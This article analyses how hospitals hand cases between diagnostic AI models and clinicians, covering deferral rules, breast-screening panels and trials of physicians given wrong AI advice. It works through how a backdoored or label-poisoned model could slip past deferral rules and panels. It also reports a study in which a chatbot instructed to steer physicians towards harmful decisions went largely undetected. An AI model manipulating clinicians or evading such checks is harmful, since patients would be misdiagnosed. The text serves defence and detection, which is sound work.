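Chatbots are a harder case because many give users only a stated confidence, not a score from inside the network. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether single brain-scan slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. For patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5% or less. With a 10% limit, one model could answer 24.4% of the slices without deferring, and the others at most 2.5%.

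The model that kept the most cases gave an average confidence of 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there. Testing only on healthy people would have been misleading, because one model made errors on fewer than 5% of healthy volunteers' slices without handing any over, but missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients. The models were fairly small, and a leading commercial one would probably do better.

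### Several experts and a limited number of hours

If several readers are available, the hospital should choose the one with the lowest sum of expected error and cost. Suppose a trainee errs on 9% of cases and costs 1 point, and a consultant errs on 3% and costs 5. Their totals are 10 and 8, so the case should go to the consultant unless the model's expected error is below 8%.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops ways to train such a rule, with mathematical guarantees. The practical problem is collecting the training data, because the usual methods need every expert's answer on every training case. For 10,000 scans and three radiologists, that means 30,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), which describes this problem, proposes asking only some of the experts about each case.

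Clinicians have time to review only some cases. Researchers often rank all the test cases by how much they need review and hand over, for example, the top 20%. A hospital can't do this, because it would have to wait for the day's last scan before deciding about the first. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) therefore sets the AI's share of the work during training. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each reader a separate long-run limit and learns the readers' strengths as cases arrive.

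Even a sensible average limit doesn't deal with a sudden backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) treats review as carrying a penalty that changes with the queue, since each new case delays later ones. Suppose the penalty is 2 percentage points on a quiet morning and 6 on a busy afternoon. If the clinician errs on 8% of cases, the hospital would hand over cases where the model's confidence is below 90% in the morning and below 86% in the afternoon. A scan that the model diagnoses with 88% confidence would get a human reading only in the morning.

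In their tests, which included medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts kept up with the work, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they didn't. The method assumes that the experts are always right, so it probably overstates the value of a review.

This flexibility would make flooding the clinicians with disputed cases more harmful, because the rule accepts more of the models' answers without review as the queue grows, and accepts all of them when the queue is full. A hospital could prevent this by reserving some reviewing time for cases in which its models contradict each other.

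### When a poisoned model is confident

If a backdoor makes a model report a tumour as "clear" with 99% confidence, the rule accepts the answer because the expected error of 1% is below the 10-point penalty for handing the case to a clinician. Ordinary errors can be almost as hard to catch, as the confident mistakes in the RadSaFE-200 experiment showed.

Accurate biopsy results in CoDoC's training data may not stop it from trusting a backdoored model, because CoDoC estimates one error rate for all cases with similar scores. Suppose 5,000 past cases have scores near zero. The model is wrong on 25 of them (0.5%) and the clinician on 200 (4%), mostly through false alarms. If the backdoor makes the model miss 10 more cancers, its error rate rises to 0.7%. If all errors count equally, that is still far below the clinician's rate, so CoDoC keeps accepting the model's low scores.

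Adding a second model can change whether a case goes to a clinician. Suppose two models make a yes-or-no diagnosis, and each errs independently on 5% of cases. When they disagree, each is wrong half the time, so a rule that uses both answers would estimate a 50% chance of error and hand the case over. If poisoning causes one model to give the wrong answer while the other gives the right one, the disagreement sends the case to a clinician.

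This works less well if one model is much better than the other. If the first errs on 1% of cases and the second on 20%, they disagree on about 21% of cases, but the first is wrong in only about 4% of those disagreements. Handing a case over carries a 10-point penalty, so the learned rule would follow the better model every time. If an attacker poisoned that model, its disagreements with the second model would not send any cases to a clinician. Sending every disagreement to a clinician would solve the problem, but about a fifth of all cases would need review.

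CoDoC's software can take scores from several models, but it uses only their average. Suppose the handover region runs from 0.25 to 0.70, and three clean models each give a faint tumour a score of 0.30, so a clinician would read the scan. If one of the models is poisoned and gives 0.01 instead, the average drops to 0.20 and CoDoC accepts the scan as clear. If the tumour were obvious, and the two clean models gave it 0.90 while the poisoned one still gave 0.01, the average would be 0.60 and the scan would still go to a clinician. Averaging therefore gives the least protection to patients whose tumours are hard to see. It would be safer to accept an answer only if every model's score lies on the same side of the handover region.

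If the models are weak, any comparison between them would take up a lot of clinicians' time. In the brain-scan test by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, an average of only 3.6 of the eight models recognised an abnormal slice, and all eight did so on fewer than 1% of these slices. A hospital that required all of them to agree would send almost every patient with a visible abnormality to a clinician.

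Another check is whether a model's confidence depends on the evidence. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes rerunning cases with normal test results in place of the ones that confirm a disease. If confidence in the diagnosis stays high, the model is probably relying on something other than those results. This could expose a backdoor that makes the model diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have, but only if the rerun cases contain the trigger.

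### When the deferral rule learns from poisoned data

An attacker could also tamper with the records that train the deferral rule instead of the diagnostic model. CoDoC can learn from very few cases. One of its US versions was trained with 26 cancers, and another improved on both the AI and the clinician after training on 40 cases from a new hospital. This helps small hospitals, but it also gives each record a lot of influence over the rule.

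Suppose 50 past cases fall in one range of scores, and the model was wrong on seven of them (14%) and the clinician on four (8%). If the clinician's error rate must be at least 2 points lower to justify a review, the rule hands over cases in this range. But if false labels on two cases make the model look right and the clinician wrong, the model appears to be wrong on five (10%) and the clinician on six (12%), so the rule stops handing these cases over. Smoothing would weaken the effect because it also counts cases with nearby scores, but a few more false labels could make up for that.

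The diagnostic model would still pass every test, since nobody has altered it. False labels could instead make the model look unreliable and send clinicians far more cases than they can handle.

A small training set is at least easier to check. A pathologist could compare 26 recorded cancers with the original biopsy reports in an afternoon. Cancers that someone has relabelled as benign would be harder to find among thousands of genuinely negative cases. A hospital could start with the cases that the clinician reported as cancer but that are recorded as negative.

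A rule that keeps learning after installation can also miss new errors. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the true answer becomes known only if an expert reviews the case. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability, so it requests many reviews early on. Once it has learned that answers at a certain confidence level are reliable, it can stop requesting reviews of them. If a later update introduces a backdoor that produces wrong answers with the same high confidence, the rule gets no evidence of those errors.

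Random checks on accepted cases would provide some. In the earlier example of a radiology department, the backdoor caused 14 wrong diagnoses a month. If clinicians reread a random 5% of accepted scans, they would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of seeing at least one of these errors in the first month, and about an 88% chance within three months. A single missed tumour would look like an ordinary mistake, so they would probably need to find several before suspecting an attack. They would find them sooner if they first reread the accepted scans on which a second model had disagreed.

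## Breast screening: how two readers' disagreements are settled

When a hospital refers a disputed case to clinicians, they must decide which reader was right. European breast screening programmes do this routinely, and their records show which women later developed cancer. CoDoC's simulations used old records of this kind. In studies since 2021, several programmes have had an AI model read new mammograms alongside radiologists. These studies show how people respond to a warning that comes only from a machine, although none involved an attacker. In four of the studies, reviewers dismissed 94% of the AI's warnings about women whom the human readers had cleared.

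### Two readers and a panel

In double reading, two trained readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms separately. If neither reports anything suspicious, she gets the all-clear. A recall means inviting her back for more images, an ultrasound scan and perhaps a biopsy.

When only one reader flags a case, the programme has to settle the disagreement before deciding whether to recall the woman. In Denmark, the most experienced screening radiologist arbitrates, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The arbitrator knows both earlier opinions and may have given one of them. Other countries use a consensus panel, in which two or more radiologists discuss the images. In some programmes, the panel also reviews cases that both readers flagged, to weed out false alarms.

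How often readers disagree depends partly on what counts as a flag. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened in Norway. Readers there score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and even a 2, "probably benign", sends the case to a panel. For 7.4% of the women, only one of the two readers flagged the case, and for another 2.9% both did. That 7.4% disagreement rate is well above the 3% to 5% that the MEDLEY team took as normal among radiologists.

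Disputed cases contain a fair number of cancers. The table also includes three smaller audits: *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), from the Coventry area; *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), from a unit in Northern Ireland; and *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013), from a London hospital.

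| Programme | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of all cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 | 23% |
| Coventry | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 | 3.6% |
| Northern Ireland | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 | not reported |
| King's College Hospital, London | not reported | not reported | 57 | 8.5% |

In Norway, about 1.9% of disputed cases turned out to be cancer, three times the rate among all the women screened. A programme with a single reader would miss some of these cancers.

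### Recall if either flags, if both flag, or ask a panel

The Norwegian counts can be used to compare three rules on the same women. Some results are ranges because some women whom the panel dismissed later developed cancer. The upper figures for cancers assume that recalling these women would have found every tumour, which is surely too optimistic, since some had not yet grown.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
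|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers flag | 14,204 | 2,327 to 2,381 | 11,823 to 11,877 |
| Let a panel decide | 19,780 | 3,024 | 16,756 |
| Recall if either reader flags | 50,022 | 3,024 to 3,418 | 46,604 to 46,998 |

Compared with recalling only when both readers agree, the panel found about 700 more cancers, with seven extra false alarms for each. Recalling every flagged woman would have found at most 394 more cancers than the panel did, with at least 76 extra false alarms for each. Panels therefore gave most of the benefit of a second reader with a small fraction of the extra false alarms, but they had to discuss 50,022 cases.

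Panels also make mistakes. Of the 30,242 women whom the Norwegian panels dismissed, 117 developed an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings, and another 277 had a cancer found at the next screening. After adjustment for age and screening history, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for women whom neither reader had flagged. A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found that panels had discussed 26.1% of the interval cancer cases at the previous screening, compared with about 10% of all cases normally.

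### AI in place of the second reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI model from the company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without knowing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI's score and markings. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

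| Readers | Sent to the panel | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When the AI replaced one radiologist, the panel reviewed 21% more cases but recalled slightly fewer women and found 11 more cancers. Under a stricter rule, the hospital could have done without the panel and recalled only women flagged by both the AI and at least one radiologist. It would have recalled 1,264 women and found at least 227 cancers. This would have avoided about 10 false alarms for every additional cancer missed, close to the Norwegian figure.

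The Stockholm study can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because women with clear readings had no further tests. A British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), had long-term follow-up. It took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's opinion with a Google model's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, and 723 of them had a cancer found at the original screening, at the next one about three years later, or in between.

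| Readers and rule | Women with cancer flagged or recalled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, recall if either flags | 403 | 3,900 |
| Two humans, with arbitration | 347 | 1,570 |
| Human and AI, recall if either flags | 473 | 5,300 |
| Human and AI, with arbitration | 356 | 1,440 |

These counts follow from the sensitivities and specificities that Warren and colleagues report. Before arbitration, the human and AI pair had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two humans, but after arbitration the lead was only nine. Most of the difference came from interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening, where an earlier warning might have helped. The human and AI pair flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but the arbitrators recalled only 8.8%.

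The workload shifted from reading to arbitration. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other centre, which also arbitrated cases that both readers flagged. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, because nobody had to do the second reading. A larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated 60% more arbitration readings and a 32% saving in total reader time. There, the human and AI pair missed 40 cancers that two humans had detected.

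### What panels do with a warning from AI alone

Three other programmes kept both human readers and added an AI as a further check. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes four Hungarian sites where an extra radiologist reviewed every case that the AI flagged and the humans had cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement in Aberdeen, with a later version of the same product. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German programme that sent the cases the AI flagged to the ordinary consensus panel.

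The table shows what happened to women whom the AI flagged but the usual double reading cleared, with the corresponding figures from Stockholm. The Hungarian row combines the extended pilot with the first seven months of routine use.

| Study | Women screened | Flagged by AI, cleared by humans | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 55,581 | 1,898 | 87 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Hungary | 25,065 | 2,210 | 70 (3.2%) | 24 |
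| Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |

Together, the reviewers dismissed 5,953 of 6,314 warnings. They still found 64 cancers that the usual double reading had missed, or about one for every 99 warnings. In Aberdeen, at least one human reader had flagged four of these cancers, but arbitrators had dismissed them before the AI's warning prompted another look. The extra work was considerable. In routine use in Hungary, the share of women whose cases needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 10.8%, and in Germany the panel discussed 2,264 cases instead of 1,403.

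Much of this work may have been avoidable. Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter AI threshold would have cut the warnings in the Hungarian row from 2,210 to 731 and still found 21 of the 24 cancers.

Most dismissals were quick. In Aberdeen, 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The most common reason for dismissing a warning was that the area looked the same as in the woman's earlier mammograms (54% of cases). Benign features accounted for another 30%.

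Panels applied different standards to flagged cases depending on who had flagged them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the Stockholm data that grouped cases this way.

| Flagged by | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
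| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

A warning from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a warning from the AI. Yet the panel found about 10 cancers per 1,000 AI warnings and five per 1,000 warnings from one radiologist. The panel gave less weight to the AI's warnings, which is the reverse of automation bias. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that it tended to dismiss them because it knew that two radiologists had already looked at the images and seen nothing.

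The panel presumably recalled the most suspicious AI-only cases, so the high cancer rate among them doesn't prove that it should have recalled many more. The later health of the women it dismissed would be better evidence. The Stockholm and Aberdeen teams planned to follow these women, but neither appears to have published the results yet.

The London study used old mammograms, so the women's later diagnoses were already known. Arbitrators overruled the AI's warnings for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. So about one in 26 of the women whose warnings were overruled had cancer or developed it by the next screening. A few of the 93 may have been flagged by both readers, since one centre also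 arbitrated such cases.

Recalling all 93 women would probably not have found all 93 cancers. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. It had marked only the cancer in just 24. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have made the arbitrators trust it less. Three quarters of the 93 had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could use for comparison but the AI could not. An unchanged appearance, which is usually reassuring, may have misled the arbitrators in these women.

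### AI that sorts cases or prompts readers

An AI can also take part in screening without counting as one of the readers. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* distinguishes independent AI readers from systems that decide how many people will read a case and systems that only mark the images.

The largest randomised trial, Sweden's MASAI, combined the last two. It assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

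ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Interval cancers occurred in 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 of 52,872 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that earlier results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

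This is good evidence that the AI helps in normal use, but we can learn little from it about whether independent readers can expose a faulty one. A backdoor that made the AI give a cancer a low risk score would remove both the AI's help and the second human reader.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of 461,818 women in Germany, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist using AI software. Radiologists chose when to use it. If one of them called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

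The software showed such alerts for 2,233 women, and radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%). This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although in some of these cases the other radiologist may have been suspicious anyway. Acceptance was much higher than in the panel studies, perhaps because clinicians take a rare and usually serious warning more seriously than a frequent one. The alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of women, whereas the AI in the panel studies flagged between 3% and 12% of women whom the humans had cleared.

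The software also labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal". Panels nevertheless discussed 8,032 women in the AI group who had this label, and found 20 cancers among them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. If a poisoned model labelled a mammogram showing cancer as normal, radiologists would also spend less time examining it.

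### A poisoned reader on the panel

Recalling a woman only when both readers flag her is the easiest of the three rules to attack, because one poisoned reader can block every recall by reporting nothing. Recalling when either reader flags prevents this, but lets a poisoned reader send large numbers of healthy women to the clinic. A panel limits both kinds of harm. Reviewers dismiss most warnings raised only by the AI, which would protect many women from false alarms, although the panel would have to spend time on each warning.

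The habit is little help against a backdoor that hides tumours, because the disagreement is then reversed, with a radiologist flagging the case and the AI reporting nothing. In Stockholm, only 3.4% of recalls found cancer when one radiologist but not the AI had flagged the case, compared with 25% when the AI agreed. A panel that works with a clean AI will learn from such figures to be reassured when the AI flags nothing, and a backdoor could exploit this well-founded trust.

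The German third-reader study gives a rough idea of the damage. The human readers and the AI together found 115 cancers. A single reader caught 88 on average, two readers caught 105, and one reader paired with the AI caught about 110. Suppose the mammograms of 115 women with similar cancers all contained a trigger that stopped the AI from flagging them. If the AI had replaced the second reader, the number of cancers flagged would drop from about 110 to 88. If it were only a third reader, the two humans would still flag 105.

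The panel might then dismiss some of the 88. In Norway, panels would have dismissed about a third of the cancers that only one reader had flagged and 2% of those that both had flagged, assuming every cancer later found in a dismissed woman had already been visible. Between 59 and 86 of the 115 women would therefore be recalled, depending on which group the poisoned cases resembled. The higher figure is more plausible for obvious tumours because the panel examines the images rather than just counting votes. For faint tumours, the number could be close to 59.

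These studies reveal less about an ensemble made up only of AI models. If a clean model flagged a tumour and a poisoned one cleared it, the panel would again face a warning that came only from a machine. It would probably dismiss fewer of these warnings than the panels in the studies did, because no radiologist would have cleared the images beforehand. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that the UK's EDITH trial will compare different AI tools across 30 sites. If the trial runs several tools on the same mammograms, researchers might be able to measure how often panels dismiss such warnings.

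Screening offers an easy way to detect a backdoor that most of medicine lacks, because biopsies soon show which recalled women have cancer. In Stockholm, radiologists flagged 2,840 women whom the AI had cleared, and 23 of them had cancer. That is about 200 disagreements a month, including one or two cancers. Suppose a backdoor hid two more cancers a month from the AI and the radiologists still caught them. After six months, the total number of disagreements would be only about 0.4 standard deviations above normal, but the number of confirmed cancers that the AI had missed would be about 22 instead of 10, almost four standard deviations above normal. A hospital should therefore count those cancers as well as the disagreements.

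The count leaves out any cancer that the radiologists also missed or the panel dismissed, and it is hard to use for small groups of patients. Even with 50,000 women, 25 of the 29 patient and equipment subgroups in the London study had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Weaknesses that nobody planted can also look like a targeted attack. The AI in the German third-reader study missed four of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, but only nine of the other 103. In London, a human paired with the AI did somewhat worse than two humans on images from Siemens machines, which supplied only 0.9% of the AI's training images. An investigator who found such a pattern would have to check the training data before suspecting sabotage.

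## Trials of physicians given wrong AI advice

Screening panels dismissed most of the warnings that came only from an AI. Physicians who get a chatbot's diagnosis, and have no colleague's reading to compare it with, accept the AI's advice much more readily. In recent randomised experiments, wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a course on AI's mistakes, and few specialists noticed when a chatbot was steering them towards harmful decisions. None of these experiments used a poisoned model, but planted errors are a reasonable substitute, because a doctor who sees only the advice can't tell where an error came from. Reviewers' performance also seems to depend on whether they form an opinion before seeing the AI's, and on how much of the models' disagreement they are shown.

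### Errors planted in half the cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside the usual references. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

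*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The altered AI advice suggested ALS, which is usually fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case notes. A physician could have caught the error by checking the advice against the notes.

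Reviewers graded each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, a reasonable alternative earns half marks, so these scores are not exactly the share of correct diagnoses.

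The average probably understates the effect of a single wrong suggestion, since three of the six suggestions were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, each flawed suggestion lowered the score on its case by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. If the others were unaffected, those who did consult it lost about 40 points per flawed case.

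However, no group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from the second group missing out on good advice. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour avoided this problem by also measuring the unaided accuracy of its 457 US clinicians. Bihorac reports that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below this baseline when they saw systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. Systematic bias is also closer than scattered errors to what a backdoor would produce.

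### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July, reports two experiments testing whether physicians learn to distrust a faulty model by seeing what happens to their patients. Physicians recruited online each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. According to an AI, 30 of the patients were highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 were not. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

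The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, regardless of their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
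| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, other patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, other patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, physicians who followed the AI's labels made the labels look accurate. At the treatment rates in the table, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recoveries among just the treated patients in each group, instead of counting all recoveries. Giving everyone the drug would have led to about 21 recoveries in each group.

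A backdoor that makes a model miss tumours could go unnoticed in a similar way, because a doctor who accepts the model's finding that a scan is clear won't order a biopsy.

When the drug was useless, the recoveries did not support the labels, yet the physicians still rated the drug as fairly effective, and as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. They had treated most of those patients, which left each physician only six or seven untreated ones for comparison.

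In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this AI significantly affected how closely they followed the labels, although the team had expected physicians who trusted AI more to follow them more closely. Choosing sceptical reviewers may therefore not help much.

The task was very artificial. The physicians had no medical history, test results or images, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, so it was reasonable for them to give the labels some weight at the start. A radiologist who can see the scan has much better grounds for overruling a model.

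### A chatbot that steers the conversation

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate manipulation of physicians by a chatbot. It was the basis for October 2026 reports that a chatbot could steer expert physicians. The 225 participants, from 42 countries, all worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases in their own field. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to support the correct options and one to steer the physician towards harmful ones.

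Physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted points with the helpful version of the AI and at 49% with the hostile version. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the hostile version, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected manipulation.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on an expert to notice a malicious model, because the physicians also used a benign version and most of those who were misled didn't report a difference. It is close to a worst case, though, because the model steered toward a harmful target throughout the conversation and could respond to what the physician wrote. An image classifier with a backdoor gives one wrong answer and can't produce arguments for it. The physicians also had only one AI to consult. A clean second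 model would presumably have contradicted many of the harmful recommendations, but the experiment doesn't show whether the physicians would have listened to it.

### Does experience protect doctors?

There is some evidence that experienced physicians resist wrong advice better than students do. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin diseases to 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each photograph and was right about 79% of the time. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents it as evidence that clinical experience acts as a "firewall".

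However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions. If those cases were of average difficulty, the typical physician would have lost about 0.3 correct answers by following every wrong suggestion.

Comparing physicians with students on the same photographs is more informative, but it relies partly on a measure that mixes trust in the AI with diagnostic skill. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got a case right only when the AI was also right. Someone who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential. Students, who know less dermatology, would look more deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than the physicians did.

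Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave practising physicians no clear protection. The two findings are compatible, since moving from student to doctor may help someone reject a wrong suggestion on a screen, while further years in practice may do little against a chatbot that keeps arguing. A hospital would be unwise to assume that assigning disputed cases to senior staff solves the problem.

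### Who should answer first?

The skin study also varied whether physicians saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. More of them were deferential when they saw it first, and the increase was largest (19 percentage points) when a language model explained the suggestion. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's later judgements shift towards the first opinion they encounter.

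*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps first. In the other, the physician answered first using ordinary references and entered that answer into the system, which then gave its own. In both groups, the AI finished with a table of agreements and disagreements and a critique of each diagnosis.

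Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% before seeing it. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% alone, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

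Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses. In a random sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answer and in 3% when it hadn't.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on a larger scale with 21 versions of eight models and 61 published hospital cases. Each model answered alone, then again after receiving a clinician's opinion and instructions to do its own analysis. An expert opinion raised the share of diagnosis lists that included the true diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because some models copied the opinion. An opinion that left out the true diagnosis lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o,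 the worst affected model.

Models that were harder to sway with bad arguments were usually harder to sway with good ones too. GPT-4o changed a correct answer 97% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and changed a wrong answer every time when the clinician argued for the right one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering changed correct answers in only 6% to 7% of cases and wrong answers in 26% to 28%.

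Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the clinician was unsure recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried. For models that conform easily, they recommend getting the model's answer before giving it the clinician's opinion. This order matters even more for an ensemble, because an opinion given to all five models becomes a shared source, and their agreement with it gives the hospital very little information.

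### Why separate answers preserve information

Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. If both answer separately, they agree on 74 of every 100 cases, and two of those shared answers (2.7%) are wrong. They disagree on the other 26, which include 18 of the clinician's 20 errors.

Now suppose the model is given the clinician's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where the two would have disagreed. They then agree on 87 cases, and 11 of the shared answers are wrong (12.6%). Disagreement exposes nine of the clinician's errors instead of 18. Agreement is now more common but much less reliable, and the clinician can't tell this from the screen.

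The greater danger with a poisoned model is that the clinician adopts its answer. Suppose 100 scans each contain a tumour and a trigger, and the model labels them all clear. A clinician who reads the scans before seeing the model's answers would disagree with it on 80. If the clinician sees the answers first and gives way on half of those 80, only 40 disagreements remain.

A hospital could keep the opinions separate as follows:

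1. Each model answers from the patient's findings alone, and the software stores the answer.
2. The clinician records a diagnosis before seeing any of the models' answers.
3. The screen shows all the answers together, and the clinician makes a final decision.
4. The software keeps both the original answers and the final decision.

The first step is difficult because a referral note may already contain another doctor's opinion. Software that separates findings from judgements, like the defence Sakib's team developed against false passages, could remove such opinions before the models receive the record.

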